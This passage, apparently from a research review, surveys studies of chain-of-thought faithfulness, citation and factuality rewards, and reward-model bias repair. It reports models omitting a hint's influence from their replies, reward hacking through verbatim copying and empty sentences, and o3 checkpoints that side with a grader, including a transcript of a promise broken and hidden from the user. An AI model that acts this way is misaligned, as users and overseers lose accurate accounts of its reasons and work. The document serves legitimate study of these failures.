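
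### Where the admission appears, and where the cue came from

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought and then a reply for the user, and the two can differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model disclosed the hint's influence in its reasoning but not in its reply. In another 11.8%, it disclosed the influence in neither. The replies therefore omitted the hint's influence in about two-thirds of the cases.

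This may be because developers often apply preference optimisation to the reply as well, so a text-based reward still shapes the part that users read. The study did not test this. Extending such a reward to the reasoning can make the reasoning less informative if it penalises what the model writes there.

The source of a cue matters too. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used cues about the user's beliefs. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. It appears either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a search of the user's emails. The cue is either a summary of the user's views or raw material, such as the emails themselves, from which the model has to infer them.

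The team tested 15 open-weight models and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views. Merely mentioning those views did not count. Among answers that followed the user's preference, all 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool output or had to be inferred than when it came from a user message. Even with identical wording, the gap between user messages and tool outputs ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for the larger OLMo model.

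A large gap in disclosure does not always mean a lot of hidden influence. If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the preference and $V$ is the share of those that record the decision, then the share of all answers with unrecorded influence is

$$U = F(1-V).$$

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those record the decision, $U$ is 20%. OLMo seldom recorded decisions based on tool outputs, but its $U$ stayed low because it also seldom followed those outputs. The gap in $U$ between tool outputs and user messages was 3 to 21 percentage points, and it again went in the same direction for every model.

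Telling the models to attribute information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. For the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because unrecorded influence rose in the user-message condition, which is not an improvement.

Gema and colleagues do not identify the cause, and none of their comparisons varies the training reward. They also used language models for scoring, and a second judge gave different absolute rates, although it reproduced the main pattern. Even so, their result limits what the earlier tests by Chua and Evans can show. Those tests put the cues in the conversation itself, so their admission rates may be too high for agents that read documents and emails on a user's behalf.

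Preference cues may also be more useful for testing newer models. The forum post *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude Opus 4 used clues in its prompts much less often than earlier models had. If a model ignores a cue, the test can't show whether its explanation would disclose the cue's influence. In Gema and colleagues' study, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on how the model received it.

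### Does leaving out a cue make an explanation unfaithful?

All these tests count leaving out a cue that influenced the answer as a fault. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) takes the strict view that reasoning is unfaithful as an explanation if it omits a cue that changed the answer, or mentions the cue without giving it as the reason for the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A short text has to leave out most of a model's computation, so a missing cue does not prove that the stated steps are false. They ran the usual cue test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the relevant responses as unfaithful in every setting. When they replaced the reasoning in those responses with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in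 many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. In those cases the written reasoning had affected the answer, although it never mentioned the cue.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models that had left the cue out of their explanations would mention it if given more attempts. With the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra attempts made little difference when the cue was a black square or an answer hidden in metadata. They take the rise for the professor cue as a sign that the explanations were incomplete rather than unfaithful.

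That inference is generous. If each response mentions the cue with probability $p$, the chance of at least one mention in $k$ independent responses is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.13$ and $k = 16$, this is 0.89. A model that mentions the professor in only about one response in eight could reach almost 90%. But a user normally sees one response, so about seven in eight users would not learn about the professor.

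Much of the disagreement is about which kind of faithfulness matters. Zaman and Srivastava show that reasoning can be causally faithful, carrying a cue's influence to the answer, without mentioning the cue. That omission matters to a user who wants to know whether an answer rests on evidence or on someone's assertion, even if the reasoning counts as faithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

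METR, which evaluates AI systems, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad in its post *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. The scratchpad can be useful for safety work without being a full account of the model's reasons. In its progress report for June to August 2025, METR says that when a model needed written reasoning to make use of a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used the clue. A model can follow a professor's stated answer without writing anything about it, because the answer needs no working out. How rarely models admit to using such cues is therefore poor evidence of how much their reasoning reveals on harder problems.

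### Moving a citation with four words

Researchers can test citations more concretely because each one points to a passage they can change. Wallat and colleagues tested them by copying a few words from a statement in a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited for it, then running the prompt again. A model that cites passages for their meaning should keep its original citation. If the citation moves to the altered passage, the model was probably matching words.

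Khan and Bhuyan adapted this test. The model had to end each sentence with exactly one citation to one of five numbered passages. In their Heath Ledger example, the copied words "Heath Ledger plays the" moved the citation from passage 1, the article about him, to the summary of a Batman cartoon, although those words don't say which part he plays.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to cite sources. When they planted words in a relevant passage that the model had not cited, it then cited that passage in 57% of cases. The rate was 55% for passages it had already cited for something else and 12% for random passages. These figures cover only answers in which the original statement appeared again.

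Khan and Bhuyan point out that some altered passages might have received a citation anyway. They therefore subtract the rate without the planted words:

$$\text{effect of planting} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{not planted}).$$

The correction matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Counting any citation of the passage, the rate was 100% without the planted words, because the researchers had selected passages that the model already cited. The raw rate of 79% to 90% with the planted words is therefore not evidence of word matching. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so some of their 55% may also come from citations that the model would have made anyway.

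For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the citation rate without planting is zero, because removing the four planted words restores the original prompt and the model repeats its original answer. Khan and Bhuyan use this version as their main measure and count only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the words.

### Agents trained on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan then compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other teams had built these three agents from the Qwen model, using reinforcement learning to teach them to search for documents and answer questions. The reward came from checking the final answer, and R-Search also earned reward for steps in its search. None of the rewards depended on which passage a sentence cited.

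The table shows how often the citation followed the planted words. The first three question sets use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web text.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

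About one in seven of the base model's citations followed the plant on Natural Questions and HAGRID, compared with one in eleven on QAMPARI and one in 35 on RAGTruth. No agent was reliably better than the base model on any set. R-Search was worse on all four, but the difference was statistically reliable only on RAGTruth (3 points, 95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8), and even that difference was not reliable under either of two alternative ways of running or scoring the test.

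The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points, which would have halved the base model's rate on Natural Questions. It could easily have missed a smaller improvement, such as a fall from 14% to 11%. The result therefore rules out a large benefit from rewarding correct answers, but not a modest one.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the reward, because the agents had both reinforcement learning and extra training on search tasks, and the study includes no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning. The agents normally run their own searches, but here they had to work from five fixed passages. This may be why Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. If it declined the questions that were hardest to cite correctly, its rate in the table is too low.

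Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a moved citation could instead be a clumsy attempt to follow the prompt, which tells the model to answer only from the passages. After the planting, the altered passage does contain some of the claim's words. That reading is hard to defend in the Ledger case, because the article about him was still there and supported the whole claim. But the researchers did not check by hand how often each reading applies.

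Even a clear case shows only that the citation depends on matching words. The base model may have got Ledger's name from passage 1 or from pretraining, and the planting test does not distinguish the two. To find out, a researcher would have to change or remove the information in passage 1 and see whether the answer changed.

The lack of improvement is still what we would expect from the rewards, since an agent that names Heath Ledger and cites the cartoon earns as much as one that cites the article. Khan and Bhuyan propose, but have not tried, running the planting test during training and penalising the model whenever its citation moves. This would target word matching more directly than rewarding supported citations.

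### Learning what the grader wants

An answer-only reward also comes from a grader, even if it is only a program that runs tests. A model might learn to do the task well, or it might learn to work out what the grader checks and satisfy that. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tried to separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They took checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one way of writing a loop in code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences.

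If $f$ is the first way of writing the loop, the measure is

$$\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader wants it} - \text{rate of } f \text{ when users want it}.$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how AI models behave, so the model cannot get the result by imitating them. The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the gap grew in the grader's favour between early and late checkpoints, on average across 14 coding evaluations. When the documents described conflicts between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. The trend was strong on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

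The team also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish the task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finished tasks and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
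|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted than the early checkpoint's did. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern. The documents may explain part of the difference, because both sets lowered promise-breaking at the early checkpoint well below its starting rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, whatever it believed about the grader.

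To check the measure, the team trained versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to please a known party. The measure usually identified that party correctly, but for the model trained to please users, its results pointed slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The team also tested a version that another organisation had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original gpt-oss-120b.

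Højmark and colleagues believe that reinforcement learning on outcomes is the main cause of the trend, but they had no matching run with a different reward for comparison. They also measured choices about code and honesty, not explanations. If their result extends to explanations, a model might give its real reasons only when it expects a grader to reward doing so.

One transcript from the promise test shows that such a model's reply can contradict its reasoning. The late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leadership wanted honesty and that the grader runs unit tests, and described its plan as "explicit deception". It then made the promise, used the tool, and did not tell the user that it had broken the promise. The team picked this transcript because it is so clear, and warns that a model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down.

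## Rewarding support from sources: citation and factuality rewards

Developers can reward a model for supporting its explanations with sources. In 2021, OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, collected quotations and answered from them. Raters chose between answers while viewing the quotations, and OpenAI trained a reward model on their choices. The team warned that a capable model might pick sources that raters would find convincing even if those sources did not represent the evidence fairly. In 2022, DeepMind's GopherCite had to back each answer with a verbatim quotation. Raters judged 80% of its answers to one set of factual questions both plausible and supported by the quotation. Its developers pointed out that a supported claim can still be false, because the source may be wrong.

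### Scoring citations claim by claim

Model judges now do most of this rating. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formula for one such reward. DR Tulu is an open 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes long reports with citations to individual snippets of text. To score the citations, a language model splits the report into claims and gives each claim $c$ two marks.

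The first mark, $r(c)$, is for support, which the paper calls recall. It is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it supports part of it, and 0 if it does not support it. A claim without a citation gets 0 if it needs one and 1 if it does not. The second mark, $p(c)$, is for relevance, which the paper calls precision. It is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it is not, and a claim without a citation gets 1. The reward combines these marks as

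$$F(c) = \frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c)+p(c)}, \qquad \text{reward} = 0.6\,\overline{F} + 0.4\,V,$$

where $\overline{F}$ is the average of $F(c)$ over all claims (with $F(c) = 0$ if both marks are 0), and $V$ is the share of cited sources that the model really retrieved.

Suppose a model retrieves the astronomy text from the earlier example, which reads "Venus is the hottest planet, because its thick carbon dioxide atmosphere traps heat," and then writes three claims about Venus.

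| Claim | Citation | $r$ | $p$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus is the hottest planet | Astronomy text | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its atmosphere is 96% carbon dioxide | Astronomy text | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A probe first sent data from its surface in 1970 | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The text gives no percentage, so it supports only part of the second claim. The third claim needs a citation and has none. The average of $F$ is 0.56, and the only cited source is real, so the reward is

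$$0.6 \times 0.56 + 0.4 \times 1 \approx 0.73.$$

Inventing a source for the third claim would lower the reward to 0.53, because only half of the cited sources would exist. Deleting the claim, which is true, would raise the reward to 0.90. An answer consisting only of the sentence from the astronomy text, with a citation, would receive the maximum reward of 1.

As the paper defines the relevance mark, the judge assesses all the text cited for a claim together, so an irrelevant citation next to a good one need not lower the mark. Voters in *Search Arena* rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, and this formula would do little to discourage adding them.

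DR Tulu's main training reward came from rubrics, and the citation reward only supplemented it. The rubrics are lists of criteria that a language model writes for each question after reading search results. During training, the language model also reads several of DR Tulu's answers and adds new criteria, including negative ones. For example, Shao and colleagues describe how a negative criterion can penalise verbatim copying that raises citation precision.

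Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision on a scientific benchmark by 25.2 points and its recall by 20.0. But when the team split one training run into two branches and switched off the citation reward in one, the branches performed comparably. The team credits the rubrics for the overall gains, so the better citations are weak evidence that the citation reward works.

### Real citations that support nothing

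Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, isolated the effect of a support reward more clearly. They trained six small models to answer questions about tables and cite the cells behind each reasoning step. A separate checker model estimated the probability that the cited cells implied the step. The paper calls this score faithfulness, but it measures source support.

The researchers first trained the models to imitate about 1,000 examples written by Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, about 99% of the cells the models cited existed, but their average support score was 0.22 out of 1. Reinforcement learning with a reward that included the support score raised the average to 0.83. When the researchers left the support score out of the reward, the largest Qwen model scored 0.12 and the largest Llama model 0.03, although their citations still pointed to real cells. Imitation had taught the models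 the form of a citation, but not how to cite the right evidence reliably. The examples may be partly responsible, because the researchers had checked their format and cell references but not whether the cells supported the steps.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the same checker supplied the reward and the final scores, and no people rated the results. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy argue that the collapse when the support score was removed from the reward makes it less likely that the models were just exploiting the checker. But a model that had learned only to satisfy the checker would also lose its high score without that reward. They also point out that reinforcement learning improved the answers, but the answers were about as good without the support score, so that improvement must have come from the rest of the reward.

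The checker received the contents of the cells without their column headings, so a step that repeats a cell may score better than one that explains what the cell means. The outputs also became much shorter, and some models ended up writing a single step.

### When the reward favours copying

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured how much copying a support reward can produce. They gave models a question and up to five retrieved passages, and asked them to answer in their own words, without citation markers. The reward was the share of sentences in the answer that a checker judged to be supported by the passages. They counted a sentence as copied if at least half its words fell inside verbatim matches of five words or more.

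Copied sentences had an advantage before any training. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and only 4.2% of those it copied. If $\rho$ is the share of sentences that are copied, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the checker accepts, then

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

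At these rates, a model that copies 30% of its sentences gets a reward of 0.88, and one that copies 80% gets 0.94, even though the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable. The checker is correct to score copied sentences higher. In another dataset, human annotators found errors in 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of self-written ones.

The table shows the ASQA results when the team trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward. The copied share is the percentage of words inside verbatim matches. "Empty" sentences are the model's own supported sentences that the checker would accept from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the percentage of expected short answers that appear in the response.

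| Training | Reward | Copied share | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

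With plain GRPO, the reward came close to its maximum while the answers became far less useful. By the end of training, 81% of them contained no sentence in the model's own words. Llama 3.1 8B instead learned to write sentences such as "A film was made" and "A song was released", which earned a reward of 99.8 with an exact match of 0.5.

DPO also increased copying, though by less when the team chose training pairs in which both answers copied almost equally. The checker accepts self-written sentences more often when their wording is closer to a passage, so choosing better-supported answers still trains the model to use the source's phrasing.

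### Why penalties moved the problem

The drift penalty is the Kullback-Leibler term that keeps a model close to its starting point. Under the exact solution given earlier, ideal training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$. Pham and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.04. If one answer has three of its four sentences supported and another has all four, their rewards differ by 0.25, and training raises the second answer's probability relative to the first's by a factor of $e^{6.25}$, or about 520. The factor is the same whether the model corrected the doubtful sentence or copied a replacement. A larger $\beta$ therefore reduces the incentives to copy and to write better sentences equally.

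In the experiment, the drift penalty held copying at its original level, but answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled.

The copy penalty subtracted up to 0.071 from the reward, in proportion to the share of the answer that was copied, so a refusal in the model's own words lost nothing. The checker must have accepted most refusals as supported, because the average reward was 92.0 even though the model declined 64.5% of the questions. When asked what Linux is and why it is so popular, a question from a different set, the model replied that the passages did not contain the answer, although they described Linux as an operating system and praised its speed and security. The team trained four models with the copy penalty and tested them on five question sets. A model judge found that the passages at least partly answered 47% of the questions they declined.

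### Giving credit sentence by sentence

GRPO makes the problem worse because it compares whole answers with others to the same question, giving every sentence in an answer the same credit. It can therefore reinforce a copied sentence in a good answer and penalise a well-supported sentence in a bad one. In samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have reinforced 72% of the copied sentences whose probability it changed, and 76% of the self-written sentences that were supported and not empty.

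Pham and colleagues propose scoring each sentence separately, a method they call Authored-Sentence Credit. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied or if the checker would accept it from the question alone. Otherwise its credit depends on $p$, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

$$\text{credit} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right).$$

A probability of 0.5 or less gives a sentence no credit, 0.7 gives 0.49, 0.9 gives 0.85, and 1 gives 1. The method then subtracts the average credit of all the sentences in the group from each sentence's credit and divides the result by the standard deviation.

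One of the paper's examples has two answers of three sentences each. All three sentences in the first answer are supported, but one is copied. The second answer has two supported sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported sentence. If the checker is certain about every supported sentence, the two methods adjust the sentences as follows. Positive numbers make a sentence more likely, and negative numbers make it less likely.

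| Sentence | GRPO | Sentence-level credit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1, copied | +1.0 | −1.4 |
| Answer 1, own words and supported (two sentences) | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Answer 2, own words and supported (two sentences) | −1.0 | +0.7 |
| Answer 2, unsupported | −1.0 | −1.4 |

The team trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters this way and tested each on five question sets, three of which were not used in training. Gemma 4 31B, which had no role in training, judged whether the passages supported the self-written sentences. The share of unsupported sentences fell in all 20 combinations of model and question set, with a median reduction of 38%. For Llama 3.1 8B on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions from the web, the share fell from 27.9% to 17.4%. A separate checker found a median increase of 46% in the number of supported self-written sentences per answer.

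The method stands out for its gain in supported content. The three alternatives in the main comparison reduced the error rate nearly as much, by 31% to 36%, but in almost every case the model also copied more, wrote less, wrote emptier sentences or refused more often. When the team kept sentence-level scoring but removed the graded credit and the tests for copied and empty sentences, Qwen3.5-9B copied more than it had before training.

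Human annotators confirmed an improvement, but a smaller one than Gemma's verdicts showed. For Llama 3.1 8B on ELI5, they labelled 24.8% of the trained model's sentences unsupported, against 33.2% for the original model. That is a reduction of about a quarter, compared with 38% by Gemma's verdicts. Part of the difference may come from the scoring rule, which counted a sentence as an error only if Gemma rated it almost certain that the passages did not support it.

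Readers may not notice much difference in the answers as a whole. Two model judges preferred the trained models' answers to the original ones in 51% and 49% of comparisons, counting ties as half. People preferred the trained models' answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, with the rest tied.

The method also discourages justified refusals, because a refusal earns no credit. The trained models answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly declined, and on those questions the judge usually preferred the refusal. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar incentive to guess, although here the incentive comes from a reward for support. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for refusing when the passages lack the answer.

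A close paraphrase can also pass the copy test, which checks only for matching words. The trained models did not obviously exploit this, and wrote fewer near-copies than the original models in 17 of the 20 combinations. Copying is a problem only for some uses. A lawyer, for example, may prefer an exact quotation, which the ordinary support reward already encourages.

### True statements that do not answer the question

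Factuality rewards are closely related, but the model usually answers from memory and the checker looks for evidence afterwards, for example by searching the web. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) re-tested five published factuality methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They rebuilt each one close to its original set-up, then compared all five by training each on the same Llama 3.1 8B model.

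None of the published results held up in full. In the common comparison, no method clearly improved on the untrained model across two sets of short questions and two sets of long answers. Two gains on biographies were statistically reliable after the researchers filtered out irrelevant claims, but one was very small and the other came from FAITH, a method that had learned to give one-word answers. FAITH's responses contained 0.6 checkable claims on average, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model, so its high share of supported claims means little.

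Another method, FactGRPO, has a reward that shows how true statements can become padding. If an answer contains $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, the main part of the reward is

$$\frac{S}{1+T}.$$

A response with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 8/11, or 0.73. Adding five true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 13/16, or 0.81. A separate term for relevance contributed little, and the measured reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims in a biography.

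The formula creates the incentive, but it is less clear that training made models act on it. FactGRPO's model put true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies, the lowest rate among the models that gave long answers, where rates ran as high as 46%. Such claims are evidently common in long answers whatever the reward.

Irrelevant claims also inflate the standard measure of factuality. Filtering them out lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general requests. These drops are upper limits, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals.

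The choice of evidence made more difference than any of the methods. When the researchers checked biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points. A true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it, so a reward based on these checks partly measures how easy a fact is to find.

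The re-test used one small model, trained each method once, updated only a small set of added weights, and gave FactGRPO a tenth of its published training. The results show that the reported gains are fragile, but longer training or larger models might still produce them. The models were also given no passages, which makes the task harder than the one Pham and colleagues set, because a reward can teach a model to leave out doubtful facts but has no obvious way to supply missing ones.

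### Where readers want a citation

DR Tulu's reward depends partly on whether a model classifies an uncited claim as needing a citation. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) compared such classifications with readers' choices. They showed 402 people pairs of sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged with problems such as vagueness or doubtful accuracy, and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation. People chose medical sentences most often, and picked them over vague ones 76% of the time.

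Eleven language models, given the same choices, agreed with people in 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Most chose sentences with Wikipedia's "citation needed" tag more often than people did; Llama 70B chose them 74.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for people. All the models chose sentences containing numbers less often than people did. Mistral Small, for example, chose them 48.0% of the time, while people chose them 61.9% of the time. If the judge in a citation reward also undervalues citations for numbers, a model could leave out those citations and lose little reward, even though readers particularly want to check numbers.

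The researchers then used about half the pairs to train five models with DPO. Their agreement with people rose by an average of 5.8% relative to each model's starting level. The smallest Llama model improved by 11.8%, from roughly 50% agreement to 56%, and two others improved by more than 9%. Mistral Small and Llama 70B got slightly worse. Only one person judged each pair, so the data can't be used to estimate how often two readers would agree. Agreement of around 60% may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

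This training covers only which sentences get a citation, so a model could put citations exactly where readers want them and still cite the wrong source every time.

### From a supported claim to the model's reasons

A supported citation gives the reader good reason to believe the claim if the source is reliable, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. Wallat and colleagues' conditions for a faithful citation include that the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The DR Tulu formula checks retrieval through $V$ and support through $r$, but has no term for causal effect. A post-rationalised citation that happens to support the statement, like the one in the Venus example, therefore receives full credit.

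By the same definition, a citation that does not support its claim is unfaithful. A support reward can therefore remove some unfaithful citations, those that a careful reader could catch by opening the source. The remaining unfaithful citations do support their claims, so checking the source will not reveal them.

A supported claim is also weaker evidence that a model used its source if the model already knew the fact. A language model can name the hottest planet without reading anything, but it would probably have to read a document written after its training to report an unusual figure from it. Questions about such figures would better test whether a citation reward teaches models to use their sources.

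One advantage of verbatim copying is that a long match with a passage is good evidence that the model took its wording from that passage, even if it could have answered without it. Rewarding a model for using its own words removes this evidence, so researchers have to change or delete the passage to test whether the model used it.

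## Repairing the reward: removing style bias and paying for faithful explanations

A citation reward covers only claims that a source can support. For everything else, developers still rely on learned reward models, which are biased towards formatting, confident wording and sometimes length. Some repairs try to remove those biases from the reward. Others score the explanation itself, and a few of these measure whether it reports what influenced the answer.

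### Correcting for length

The simplest repair subtracts a fixed amount for every character in an answer $y$:

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|.$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$, an extra 500 characters lower the score by half a point. A more flexible repair uses regression to estimate how the reward usually changes with length, then subtracts that estimate from each score. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) compared both repairs with their own method, which edits the reward model's neurons, the individual values it computes on the way to a score. The table shows how often the reward model FsfairX chose the right answer on RM-Bench.

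| Repair | Right answer has the fancier style | Wrong answer has the fancier style | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron edit | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The regression gained 30 points where the wrong answer had the fancier style and lost 29 where the right answer did. It had reversed the style bias, but this was not visible in the overall average.

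### Editing the reward model

For the neuron edit, Shinoda and colleagues scored 500 examples and looked for neurons whose values rose or fell most consistently with one of five features: length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and words shared with the question. When the reward model scores a new answer, the method sets those neurons to their median values, so answers differ less on these features in the rest of the calculation.

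In one example, the question was why leaves change colour in autumn. FsfairX gave −3.03 to a long answer with bold text that credited an invented "autumn hormone", and −3.05 to a short, correct answer about chlorophyll. After the edit the scores were −3.13 and −3.06, so the correct answer scored higher.

The table suggests that such reversals were rare. Shinoda and colleagues present the lack of a trade-off as the method's main advantage, but for FsfairX the method changed only about 1,900 of 2.2 million neurons and had little effect in either direction. They also used the repaired scores to choose DPO pairs for Llama 3 8B. Which repair did better depended on whether the test adjusted for length. Without the adjustment, the neuron edit raised the trained model's win rate from 49.7% to 51.2%, while the fixed length penalty lowered it to 46.9%. With the adjustment, the penalty reached 44.0%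 and the neuron edit 39.5%.

*BiasReducer* edits only the final weights, which turn the reward model's activations into a score. It prepares a correction for each of several features, then chooses which to apply to a new dataset by checking how strongly the scores follow each feature and how much each correction would change them. This requires no preference labels. Averaged over five reward models, the edits raised accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench-Hard, 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench and 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict. The Arena-StyleConflict gain only brought average accuracy from 32.8% to 50.8%, about the level of guessing.

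### Training on altered answers

All these repairs need a list of biases in advance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents CROME, a method that starts instead from the qualities an answer should have. For each question, a language model lists qualities that matter, such as accuracy or conciseness. It then improves a weak answer on one of these, or worsens a good one, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

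One weak answer named changes in land use as a cause of global warming. The version improved for accuracy explained that darker surfaces absorb more radiation, but it was also longer, so a reward model trained on the pair could learn to favour length instead of accuracy. To counter this, Srivastava and colleagues attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties. For example, they pair two summaries of a seventeenth-century comedy with a question about computer cables. Neither summary answers the question, so no difference between them should matter. The reward model has to give both answers the same score to match the label, which discourages it from rewarding any feature that differs between them, including features nobody has identified.

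CROME raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.3%, with larger gains on its safety and reasoning questions. The tie labels help only if the reward model applies what it learns from them when answers are on topic. It could instead learn that off-topic answers always tie, and keep its biases everywhere else. The method also depends on the language model's list, because if that list includes a clear structure, the reward model will continue to reward the conventional form.

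### When one bias replaces another

Even a repair that removes its target can cause a different bias to grow. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this by training Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and a penalty on length. The reward was

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{tokens}}{100},$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and four training runs for each value.

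| Measure | No penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

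This is partly because hedges add length. At $\lambda = 8$, a hedge of a dozen tokens lowers the reward by 0.96 points. The reward model in this experiment, Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, already gave hedged answers lower scores in the audit by Fein and colleagues, so dropping the hedge both reduced the length penalty and raised the model's score.

A simplified calculation shows why the substitution can occur even without a penalty, when a repair only removes a bonus for length. Suppose the reward is $g_L L + g_C C$, where $L$ is length and $C$ is expressed confidence, both measured in standard deviations from the SFT model's average. Suppose also that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Under the exact solution for ideal training, the averages shift by

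$$\Delta L = \frac{g_L + \rho\, g_C}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta C = \frac{g_C + \rho\, g_L}{\beta}.$$

Because hedged answers tend to be longer, take $\rho = -0.5$, and set $g_C = 1$ and $\beta = 1$.

| Weight on length ($g_L$) | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original bias) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
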